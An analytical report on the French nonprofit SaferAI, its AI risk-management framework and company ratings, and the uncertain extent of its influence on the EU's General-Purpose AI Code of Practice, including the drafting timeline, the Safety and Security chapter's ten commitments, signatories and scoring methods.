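# SaferAI's risk-management proposals and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

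## What SaferAI is and how the EU code was written

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that adapts risk-management methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to the development of advanced AI. It also rates AI companies on how well they manage risk. In 2024 and 2025 its staff took part in drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its longest chapter, Safety and Security, deals with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable of these models can cause.

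Much of that chapter resembles what SaferAI recommends. A company has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, work out how its model could lead to harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and name the people responsible for the result. It is harder to tell whether any of this came from SaferAI. Hundreds of people and organisations commented on the drafts, and the experts who wrote the text signed confidentiality declarations that run until July 2030. Several of the ideas were also standard practice in other fields long before anyone applied them to AI.

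### SaferAI's staff and work

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023, having earlier co-founded EffiSciences, an organisation that runs training in responsible AI. He led SaferAI as executive director, for a time without a salary. By May 2026 his profile on the OECD's AI policy site listed him as founder and board member. Henry Papadatos, the managing director, has a degree in robotics and data science and worked on the technical side of the ratings. Malcolm Murray, the head of research, was a managing vice-president at the consultancy Gartner and has more than ten years' experience in risk management. Chloé Touzet, the head of policy, spent five years at the OECD researching employment and social affairs. James Gealy, who heads the work on technical standards, was an aviation engineer.

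Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, gave SaferAI most of his remaining grant budget on the funding platform Manifund. He thought SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management, but worried that its inexperienced leadership was running too many projects at once. SaferAI has not published a full list of its funders. One documented funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended that he give SaferAI $311,000, including a $111,000 pledge to match other donations.

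The work falls into three lines, and the first supplies the ideas for the other two. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier safety frameworks, the policies AI developers publish on managing severe risks from their most capable models, generally ignore the risk-management literature and depart from its norms without a clear reason. Most lack a well-defined risk tolerance, a level of risk stated in advance that must not be exceeded. Campos and colleagues propose an alternative with four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process inside the company. They want developers to do most of the preparatory work before the final training run, so that only measurement and open-ended testing remain once the model exists.

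SaferAI's second line of work is rating companies' risk management. According to its *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the staff first built a version of the framework and then turned it into a grading scheme. No company came close to the grade for strong risk management, which required a score above 4 out of 5. Chow (2024) reported the first results in *TIME* on 2 October 2024, with Elon Musk's xAI in last place. SaferAI later widened the scheme to 65 criteria scored as percentages, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies.

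SaferAI's third line of work is quantitative risk modelling. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines step-by-step scenarios of harm with numerical estimates. The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. The estimates come from human experts and from language models that simulate experts, both working from benchmark scores. Both papers date from December 2025, five months after the Code, so they cannot have shaped it. Murray and colleagues cite the Code's emphasis on risk modelling as one reason for doing the work. SaferAI's interest in numbers is older, however, and already appears in the framework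 and the first ratings.

SaferAI also works through standards bodies. Campos is a technical expert at ISO/IEC, which sets international standards, and at CEN-CENELEC, its European counterpart. SaferAI has taken part in the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI and in a consortium that the US standards institute NIST convened.

### Why the AI Act needed a code

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The EU's legislators added such rules in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Three articles of the final Act matter most for models with systemic risk.

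Article 51 sets out which models these are. A model is presumed to have the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models above the threshold.

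Article 55 sets out what the providers of these models owe. CSET counts four duties:

- evaluate the model, in order to find and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- secure the model against digital and physical attack.

The second duty is the broadest and vaguest. Article 55 does not specify what counts as an assessment or how much risk may remain when a company releases a model.

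Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill that gap. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates their drafting. Neither the Council nor the European Parliament had proposed such codes in its own version of the Act. Negotiators added them during the closed final talks, and the idea apparently goes back to an informal paper of November 2023 in which France, Germany and Italy objected to binding, untested rules for these models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". No company has to sign a code, but one that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it obeys the Act.

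Signing the code helps a provider demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the AI Office can still find against a signatory in a particular case. CSET overstates the benefit when it says that signatories gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume they comply. Under the Act, providers gain that presumption only by following harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers still have a practical incentive to sign, because the Commission has promised signatories more trust and a lighter administrative burden.

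### Three drafts and a final text

The Act required a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after it entered into force. The AI Office ran a consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September, two days before SaferAI released its first ratings.

The first draft followed on 14 November 2024. It ran to 36 pages, and the chairs' opening statement to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked participants for written feedback by 28 November. The second draft, on 19 December, had 66 pages and a new structure of commitments, measures and performance indicators. The AI Office surveyed participants on it and took written comments until 15 January 2025. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs cautioned that they had not necessarily settled on the passages left unchanged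 from the first draft and might not have reached them yet, so a sentence's survival from November to December is weak evidence that anybody defended it.

The AI Office had planned the third draft for mid-February and published it on 11 March 2025. By the chairs' account, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mainly streamlined, clarified and simplified the text. It contained eighteen commitments, sixteen of them for models with systemic risk. Participants could comment until 30 March, and further written and oral exchanges followed. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, with ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter. The Commission published no drafts in between, so outsiders can compare the third draft with the final text but cannot see the order in which the changes came or which argument preceded which edit.

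Four working groups did the drafting. Group 1 handled transparency and copyright, which apply to nearly all general-purpose models. The other three dealt only with models that carry systemic risk:

| Working group | Subject | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna |
| 3 | Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist at the Université de Montréal |
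| 4 | Governance of risk within the company | Marietje Schaake, former Dutch member of the European Parliament |

These three groups jointly produced the Safety and Security chapter. According to Papadatos's OECD profile, Bengio supported SaferAI's ratings, so at least one chair knew the organisation's work and thought well of it. This is not evidence that he used any of it in the text.

The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs were independent experts whom the AI Office selected but did not pay. They had unusual freedom because, unlike a European standards committee, they did not have to work towards consensus. They could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, and sometimes did. But the AI Office framed the questions in the first consultation, gave legal advice and worked with the chairs throughout. The Code also needed companies to sign it, and the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents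 the member states, to find it adequate. The final text very probably reflects what all of these parties would accept.

Model providers had better access than other participants. The AI Office held separate workshops for them with the chairs. After the second draft, for example, the European Commission scheduled working-group meetings for the week of 13 January 2025 and a workshop for providers the following week, after the deadline for written comments. Other participants met the chairs in large online sessions where few could speak, although a chair was free to meet anyone who asked. Article 56 of the Act gives some support for this difference, since providers may "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other experts may "support" the process. SaferAI was in the second group. According to the earlier grant write-up on Manifund, AI companies were lobbying hard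 against safety standards from civil society, and many of SaferAI's initiatives might fail even if its staff did everything well.

### The Safety and Security chapter

The final chapter centres on a loop. Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the systemic risks it could pose, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory adds mitigations and starts again from identification. It may release the model only once it judges the risks acceptable. After release, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it set beforehand and monitors how people use the model. It repeats the full loop if its reasons for judging the risks acceptable no longer hold, or if the use of the model changes substantially.

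Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. They set their own standard of acceptable risk, but as CSET notes, the Code requires them to write it down in advance, which makes the standard harder to relax when a launch date approaches.

The ten commitments build the loop and the paperwork around it. The explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through them measure by measure; in brief they are these:

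| Commitment | What a signatory undertakes |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a policy for managing systemic risk |
| 2. Systemic risk identification | List the risks and build scenarios for them |
| 3. Systemic risk analysis | Test the model, then model, estimate and monitor each risk |
| 4. Systemic risk acceptance determination | Set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if the model meets them |
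| 5. Safety mitigations | Reduce the risk from the model's behaviour and use, for example by filtering and staged access |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Safety and Security Model Reports | Show the AI Office, model by model, how the company assessed and reduced the risks |
| 8. Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk to particular people |
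| 9. Serious incident reporting | Track incidents and report them within fixed deadlines |
| 10. Additional documentation and transparency | Keep records, and publish summaries where necessary |

This process would be familiar to anyone who has worked in an older safety-critical industry. Campos and colleagues start from a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, which found five steps common to risk management across many fields: planning, which includes setting the level of acceptable risk; identifying risks; analysing their probability and consequences; treating them; and monitoring both the risks and the treatments. SaferAI's framework moves the setting of acceptable risk into analysis, makes monitoring part of treatment, and adds governance as a separate component, for which Campos and colleagues cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as the precedent. The Code's loop is another arrangement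 of the same steps. Competent drafters would probably have produced a similar outline even if SaferAI had never existed, so the likeness at this level is not evidence that SaferAI influenced the Code. Such evidence would have to come from finer detail, such as a distinctive term or a particular way of connecting two thresholds.

### Who signed

Twenty-six companies initially signed the Code. On 1 August 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board published their findings that the Code was adequate. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply the next day. Providers of models placed on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

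In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 signatories of the whole Code. By September 2026 the same page listed 21, as eight had gone and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission gave no reason on the page. None of the eight is a major developer, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all remain. The Safety and Security chapter probably has no practical effect for many of the smaller signatories, because it applies only to providers of the few models with systemic risk.

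xAI, the company at the bottom of SaferAI's first ratings, signed the Safety and Security chapter and nothing else, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was still absent from the list in September 2026. So were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market owes the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory does, and has to persuade the AI Office with a method of its own.

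## What is known of SaferAI's submissions, and how uptake can be tested

Three senior people at SaferAI have spoken publicly about the Code and the organisation's connection to it, and two of them say they took part in the drafting. None has said publicly which proposals SaferAI put forward, and nobody outside the organisation appears to have confirmed that any of its proposals changed the text.

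### What SaferAI's staff have said

Malcolm Murray, SaferAI's head of research, gives the most specific account, saying that he contributed as a member of the working group on risk governance. He could therefore reach the people drafting the rules on responsibility within companies, but his membership does not show what he asked for. Murray has also said that the finished Code adheres closely to frameworks such as SaferAI's and NIST's.

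Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's managing director, published the commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (Papadatos, 2025) two days after the final text of the code came out. According to its author's note, he gave feedback in a public process that drew input from over 1,400 stakeholders. He calls risk modelling and risk estimation a major advance over what companies did before, but does not credit SaferAI with either.

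SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, described the Code and the process that produced it in a talk on 19 August 2025, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). He counted more than ten workshops with model providers and named METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the research institute RAND among the participants. When he introduced SaferAI, he mentioned its advice to governments and companies, its research and its ratings, but not any submission to the Code.

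Campos spoke of the Code like a well-informed outsider. He especially liked the idea of asking companies for a small random sample of inputs and outputs from their model tests, which he credited to the AI Office. The rules on internal responsibility for risk were among the sections that surprised him most. Whistleblower protection was in three drafts but not in the final text. He suspected that one of the biggest companies had pushed for its removal, but said he was not sure.

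Campos's one remark on how the two texts are related is that the Code has "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework. This could mean that the drafters started from the framework and improved it, or equally that the Code is a better document, whatever its drafters had read. The rest of his talk fits the second reading, since he went on to explain the Code as an application of traditional risk management. Murray's remark is also ambiguous. He places SaferAI's framework beside NIST's, pointing to a similarity without saying who borrowed what from whom.

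These people all work for SaferAI or sit on its board, so they have an interest in its reputation, but their claims are modest and there is little reason to doubt them. SaferAI is partly funded by grants, and proof that it had shaped an EU rulebook would help it raise money. Their restraint is therefore evidence that SaferAI has no large contribution to point to, though only mild evidence, because an organisation that advises both governments and AI companies may prefer to leave the credit to the drafters.

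### The missing submissions

No submission by SaferAI to the opening consultation or on any of the drafts appears to be public. A request under the EU's access-to-documents rules may still uncover one.

Other participants published their submissions. CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) is a Brussels civil-society group's response to the November draft. Communia (2024), an association that promotes the public domain, posted its answers to the consultation. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP, 2025), which belonged to three of the four working groups, released comments complaining that the third draft had moved further from the spirit of the Act. The chairs' confidentiality declarations evidently did not stop participants from publishing their own writing.

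Official summaries are unlikely to reveal more about SaferAI's submissions. According to the consultation form that Communia filled in, the AI Office would report aggregated results and would not quote respondents directly. There were also 1,117 submissions before the chairs published their third draft. The consultation drew 427, and according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 354 followed the first draft and 336 the second. Another round of comments came after the third draft.

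The companies' positions are just as hard to determine. The European Commission (2024) announced that the first workshop for providers would follow Chatham House rules, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes, but only with plenary participants. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company had already asked for something SaferAI also wanted, or had opposed it.

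The chairs described their influences only by category. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the literature on AI governance, international approaches, earlier EU codes such as the one on disinformation, industry best practice, and the expertise of providers and working-group members. SaferAI could fall under the literature, the expertise of working-group members, or both, as could dozens of other organisations.

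This report therefore has to use SaferAI's published framework in place of its submissions. Although the framework is a fair guide to what SaferAI wanted, it is a poor guide to what it requested. An experienced participant may request less than it wants because it expects only modest amendments to be accepted. Staff may also have raised points about a draft's wording that do not appear in the framework. If the Code lacks something SaferAI recommends, the drafters did not necessarily refuse a request for it.

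### What SaferAI had published, and when

SaferAI began criticising company policies before it had a full alternative to offer. In 2024 it published a short assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Campos and colleagues later cited this assessment to support their own criticism of developers' frameworks.

The first version of SaferAI's framework and the first ratings were public by October 2024. That version of the framework had three parts: identifying risks, setting a risk tolerance and analysing risks against it, and mitigating risks. In it, SaferAI already asked developers to state acceptable risk in numbers and to use harm scenarios to connect that level of risk to model capabilities and safeguards. It did not cover companies' internal governance. SaferAI's staff explained at the time that governance affects every other part of risk management,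 so scoring it separately might count the same thing twice. They planned to cover it in the next version.

The first draft of the Code came out six weeks after the ratings, which left time for the chairs to read SaferAI's work, but the formal consultation had closed two weeks before the ratings appeared. In its press release *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the Commission said the draft was based on the consultation and a workshop for providers. SaferAI is not a provider, so if it influenced the first draft, it did so through a consultation response that is not public, through a private conversation, or because a chair had come across its published work.

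The fuller paper by Campos and colleagues followed in February 2025, between the second and third drafts. It added the governance part, covering decision-making, advice and challenge, culture, board oversight, audit and transparency. It also used more technical terms. What SaferAI's staff had called capability thresholds and mitigation objectives in October became thresholds on key risk indicators (KRIs), which measure the level of risk, and on key control indicators (KCIs), which measure how well the safeguards work.

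The paper's effect is hard to trace because it was published late in the drafting process. Written comments on the second draft had already closed, and the third draft was only weeks away. The chairs had probably settled much of the third draft before they could have read the paper, although the final round was still to come.

The Code could also have influenced SaferAI. By February, SaferAI's staff could have read two drafts, and Murray, who co-wrote the paper, belonged to the working group discussing governance. The paper cites neither draft, and for governance it relies on older sources such as banking supervisors, stock-exchange rules and aviation's practice of protecting people who report mistakes. This makes borrowing from the drafts less likely but does not rule it out.

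### A test of uptake

With the submissions missing, the comparison of each SaferAI proposal with the Code turns on three questions:

1. Is the idea in the final text, and in what strength?
2. Had SaferAI published its version before the draft in which the idea first appears?
3. Did the same idea have another likely source?

Whether a proposal was taken up depends only on the Code's final text. A proposal counts as taken up if the Code commits signatories to roughly what SaferAI recommends, and as taken up in part if the Code contains the idea but narrows it, makes it optional or leaves the decisive choice to the company. Otherwise it counts as not taken up. The wording needs close reading, because a commitment can be weaker than a recommendation that uses nearly the same words. An idea can also stay in the text from November to July but become much weaker between drafts.

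Publication dates can rule out a paper as the source of an idea, but they can't rule out other routes. If an idea was in the November draft and SaferAI first published it in February, the drafters did not get it from the February paper, but they might have got it from Murray or from an answer to the consultation. This matters most for governance, because SaferAI had a member in the relevant working group months before it published a position. Publication in October shows only that the chairs could have read a proposal before they wrote the first draft, since many things published by then never reached them.

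The search for other sources matters most. A match between the two texts is evidence of SaferAI's influence only to the extent that the match would have been less likely without SaferAI. To illustrate with invented figures, if an idea SaferAI had successfully argued for would appear in the Code 90% of the time, and would have appeared 80% of the time anyway, finding it there multiplies the odds of influence by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If the idea would otherwise have appeared only 10% of the time, the multiplier is 9. Nobody can measure these probabilities for the Code, but it is usually possible to tell a common idea from an unusual one.

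Another participant's experience shows that a match between an organisation's recommendations and the Code can be weak evidence of influence. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with civil society and academics, contributed to all four working groups. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the finalised text reflects most of its recommendations. It welcomes outside evaluation of models, monitoring after release and incident reporting, and SaferAI's framework contains versions of all three. Both organisations can find what they wanted in the Code, but at most one of them can have been decisive on any given point, and possibly neither was, if the chairs had intended to include these measures from the start.

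The best evidence that SaferAI influenced the code would be an idea that was missing from the first two drafts, appeared in the February paper, entered the third draft or the final text in recognisably the same form, and had no other obvious advocate.

### Where else the ideas could have come from

The drafters had a legal reason to consult established sources, because Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account. In the third draft, the chairs said these include standards and metrics from standard-setting bodies and AI safety institutes. SaferAI built its framework from much of the same material.

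ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, sets out much the same steps that Raz and Hillson found across industries. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk in AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI. Campos and colleagues describe both AI standards as useful for frontier models and take their definition of risk identification from a related standard on assessment techniques. According to *James Gealy* (AI Standards Hub), SaferAI's head of standards co-leads the European standard on AI risk management. That work runs alongside the Code and is not evidence that SaferAI contributed to it.

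Each of the four components of SaferAI's framework has a counterpart among the four functions of NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Governance corresponds to Govern, identification to Map, analysis to Measure and treatment to Manage.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are closer to the Code in substance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, and thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, agreed at the Seoul summit to publish their own by February 2025. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Seoul is a more likely source than SaferAI for the general idea of setting a limit beforehand and stopping when a model exceeds it, because governments had endorsed the text and many of the companies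 that would be asked to sign the Code had already accepted it.

Developers' own frameworks supplied more specific precedents. Campos compared the Code's risk committee to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and its requirement for a written account of how a model should behave to OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic's policy already tied levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Campos and colleagues use the same "if-then" logic and credit it to a 2024 paper by Holden Karnofsky. But the developers' frameworks are not entirely independent of SaferAI. Campos said in his talk that SaferAI co-wrote the one published by G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

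Some of the chairs had worked on these questions before. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, had co-written research on risk thresholds for frontier AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he was head of policy. Murray was a research affiliate there. In May 2024 the two men and four others co-wrote *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), which GovAI staff and affiliates sent to the US institute. Another of the six, Leonie Koessler, had written a review with Jonas Schuett of risk-assessment techniques from other industries, and SaferAI's framework cites that review. Murray's GovAI page, *Malcolm Murray*, features a paper on third-party checks on whether companies comply with their safety frameworks.

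These ties make it more plausible that Anderljung would have listened to Murray, but they also make similarities between the code and SaferAI's framework weaker evidence of uptake. Where the governance commitments resemble the framework, both may come from conversations at GovAI before the drafting began. SaferAI also took ideas from the chairs. Campos and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI that Yoshua Bengio co-wrote.

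The test can be applied to a single idea, security levels. In October 2024 SaferAI's staff gave an example in which a model with a certain capability would need a named level of protection against theft. The final Code requires signatories to set a security goal, which Campos reads as essentially "security level three", meaning protection against all non-state attackers, including a company's own employees. So the idea is in the Code, and SaferAI had published it before the first draft. But the levels come from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, which SaferAI's February paper cites. Campos also says RAND took part in the drafting, so its researchers could themselves have argued for the levels.

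## The ratings of AI developers as evidence in the drafting

SaferAI's ratings score AI developers against its risk-management framework. The chairs of the Code had to decide how much to ask of developers, and the scores gave them one measure of how much developers already promised. Because the ratings were based on the framework, a drafter who agreed that a company deserved a low score also partly accepted SaferAI's view of what good risk management is.

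### Two editions on two scales

The first edition, of 2 October 2024, graded six companies from 0 to 5 on the three parts of SaferAI's framework at the time: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and mitigation. SaferAI's researchers also assessed the companies' red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws) but did none of their own. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2, a "moderate" score. xAI received 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management. Campos told Chow that the ratings would fill a gap as long as governments did not assess the companies.

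The second edition of the ratings appeared on 17 July 2025, with 65 criteria and scores in percentages. TIME reported that no company did better than "weak" and gave the results for five of them.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 ("moderate") | 35% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% |
| Meta | "very weak" | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% |

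The sixth company in the first edition was Mistral AI, which SaferAI rated "very weak".

The 2024 and 2025 scores cannot safely be compared, because SaferAI changed both its criteria and the documents it read. In 2024 the researchers read everything a company had made public, including research papers and system cards, which are reports on individual models. In 2025 they read only the frontier safety frameworks, and they added governance to the criteria. TIME compared the two editions by converting the older scores into percentages, and reported that Meta had risen from 14% to 22%. By the same conversion, Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 is 44%, so its score would have fallen by nine points.

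Such a change lowers the score of a company that publishes a lot of safety research but promises little. Campos described Google DeepMind in roughly these terms. Its score was twice Meta's in the first edition, as Semafor noted, but fell below Meta's in the second. Some of the movement in scores, however, reflected real changes at the companies. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed from its policy a commitment to deal with insider threats at that level of capability, which Campos called "very bad process". It is not possible to tell from the published scores how much of Anthropic's fall came from that edit and how much from the new method.

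### How the researchers build a score

Each of the 65 criteria has a checklist of things that a company's framework should contain. The researchers compare the framework with the checklist and choose one of seven values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the matter |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | It addresses it partly, with few details |
| 50% | It has a structured approach with important gaps |
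| 75% | It covers the matter in detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It covers it comprehensively |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller near the ends because the researchers wanted to distinguish saying nothing from a bare mention. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than loose ones such as "we may consider". Some criteria let a company earn the same mark in two ways. For instance, a company with thorough outside evaluation can get full marks even if its internal evaluation is poor.

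The researchers then combine the marks, weighting each criterion by how important they think it is. A scoring sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a California nonprofit that publishes its own index of AI companies' safety, shows the calculation. The sheet does not name SaferAI, but its criteria and weights match SaferAI's.

Meta's mark for risk modelling is a good example. The quality of the method depends on three criteria. Meta got 75% for defining its method precisely, 10% for having a way to feed red-teaming results into its risk models, and 25% for giving priority to severe and probable risks. With weights of 70%, 15% and 15%, this gives:

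0.70 × 75 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 25 ≈ 58%

The method makes up 40% of the mark for risk modelling. Another 40% depends on whether the company has published risk models for every kind of risk it identified, where Meta got 90%. The last 20% is for outside validation, where it got 50%:

0.40 × 58 + 0.40 × 90 + 0.20 × 50 ≈ 69%

Risk modelling in turn makes up 40% of the mark for risk identification. Meta did badly on the rest, with 13% for its coverage of known risks (weight 40%) and nothing for its search for unknown ones (weight 20%):

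0.40 × 13 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 69 ≈ 33%

Risk identification makes up a quarter of the overall score, and the rest comes from risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment and risk governance. Meta's 75% for a precisely defined method, one of the highest marks in the ratings, therefore adds only about two points to its overall result. A high overall score requires doing well on many criteria at once, which no company does.

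### Twelve frameworks compared

In December 2025 SaferAI's researchers published a paper that scored all twelve companies that had published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. The researchers describe SaferAI's 2024 ratings as their "first iteration", so the paper belongs to the same series. One researcher first assessed risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another assessed governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency between companies. The team read over 100 pages of company policy and wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions.

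The paper's first version gave scores from 8% to 35%. A later revision, which mentions events of February 2026, lowers the top score to 34%. The revised scores are the current ones:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
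| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
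| Best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Mistral AI received no score because it had not published a framework. The first edition, by contrast, had marked it down.

The bottom row describes a hypothetical company. For each criterion, the researchers took the highest mark any of the twelve companies had achieved, then applied the usual weights. SaferAI had previously published similar figures of 53% on its ratings website, according to beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, and 52% in the paper's first version. Every provision behind the 54% already exists in some company's policy, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting its peers' provisions. However, no company has yet tried to carry out all of these provisions together, and some would cost more than others.

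The gap between best and typical practice is widest in governance. The best provisions combined would score 75%, but the median score is 20%, so good examples exist but few companies follow them.

In risk analysis, the best provisions combined score only 39%. No company states its risk tolerance as a probability of a given harm, and eight of the twelve score 10% or less for numerical thresholds on dangerous capabilities. Most use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI is a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company gives a number for how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

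The companies' policies on halting development when safeguards fall short are also weak. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI score highest, at 50%. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards are adequate.

On risk identification, most companies track two to four kinds of risk and rarely explain why they leave others out. None commits to a process for discovering new kinds. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios of harm. xAI breaks down the use of AI to design a biological or chemical weapon into five steps.

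Marks for risk treatment vary most on protecting the model from theft. Amazon gets 74% for nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses, while xAI and Naver get 0%. The median for measures against losing control of a model is 6%. Anthropic gets full marks for saying how often it will evaluate its models, by both time and computing power, but seven of the twelve companies get 10% or less on this.

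Some of these marks are already out of date. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. They also left out Anthropic's separate compliance framework from December 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approach, but these sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The institute also urges Anthropic to reverse version 3's retreat from its commitments to pause, so Anthropic's 50% score for its policy on halting development would probably be lower today.

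### What the drafters could have seen

Only the first edition of the ratings, published six weeks before the first draft, could have informed the Code. The second came out a week after the final text, and the paper on twelve companies five months after.

Yoshua Bengio's endorsement, which Chow quoted on the day the ratings were released, is the best evidence that the ratings reached somebody who was writing the Code. "We can't let them grade their own homework," Bengio wrote of the companies. This shows only that he wanted outsiders to check the companies' work, a view many people held without accepting any of SaferAI's criteria.

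The ratings were more useful as publicity than as guidance for drafting. A chair with no time to read a risk-management paper could learn from a news story that the best of six leading companies had earned less than half marks. That would have supported the case for a demanding code, whatever its contents. The scores would not have helped much with the drafting itself, because a drafter could not tell from a rating of "weak" which duties to impose on a company or how to word them. The criteria behind the scores would have been more useful, but they came from the framework, which was public by the same date.

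A simpler explanation for any resemblance between the criteria and the Code is that both were written with the EU AI Act in mind. Chow reported that SaferAI had designed its grading to be compatible with standards under the Act and the G7's Hiroshima process. The Code's drafters had to spell out duties in the same Act, so the two documents were likely to overlap. SaferAI's researchers mention the overlap in a footnote to their paper but do not claim to have caused it. They suggest that someone could map their criteria onto the Code to help assess compliance.

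The ratings may instead have influenced the Code indirectly, if low grades pushed companies into writing policies that the chairs then treated as precedents. In October 2024 Campos told Chow he hoped xAI would publish something within six months, and by July 2025 xAI had a score of 18%. But xAI and the other rated companies either had a framework already or had promised one at the Seoul summit, more than four months before the first ratings. The ratings may have affected how thorough the policies were, but the companies would probably have written them anyway.

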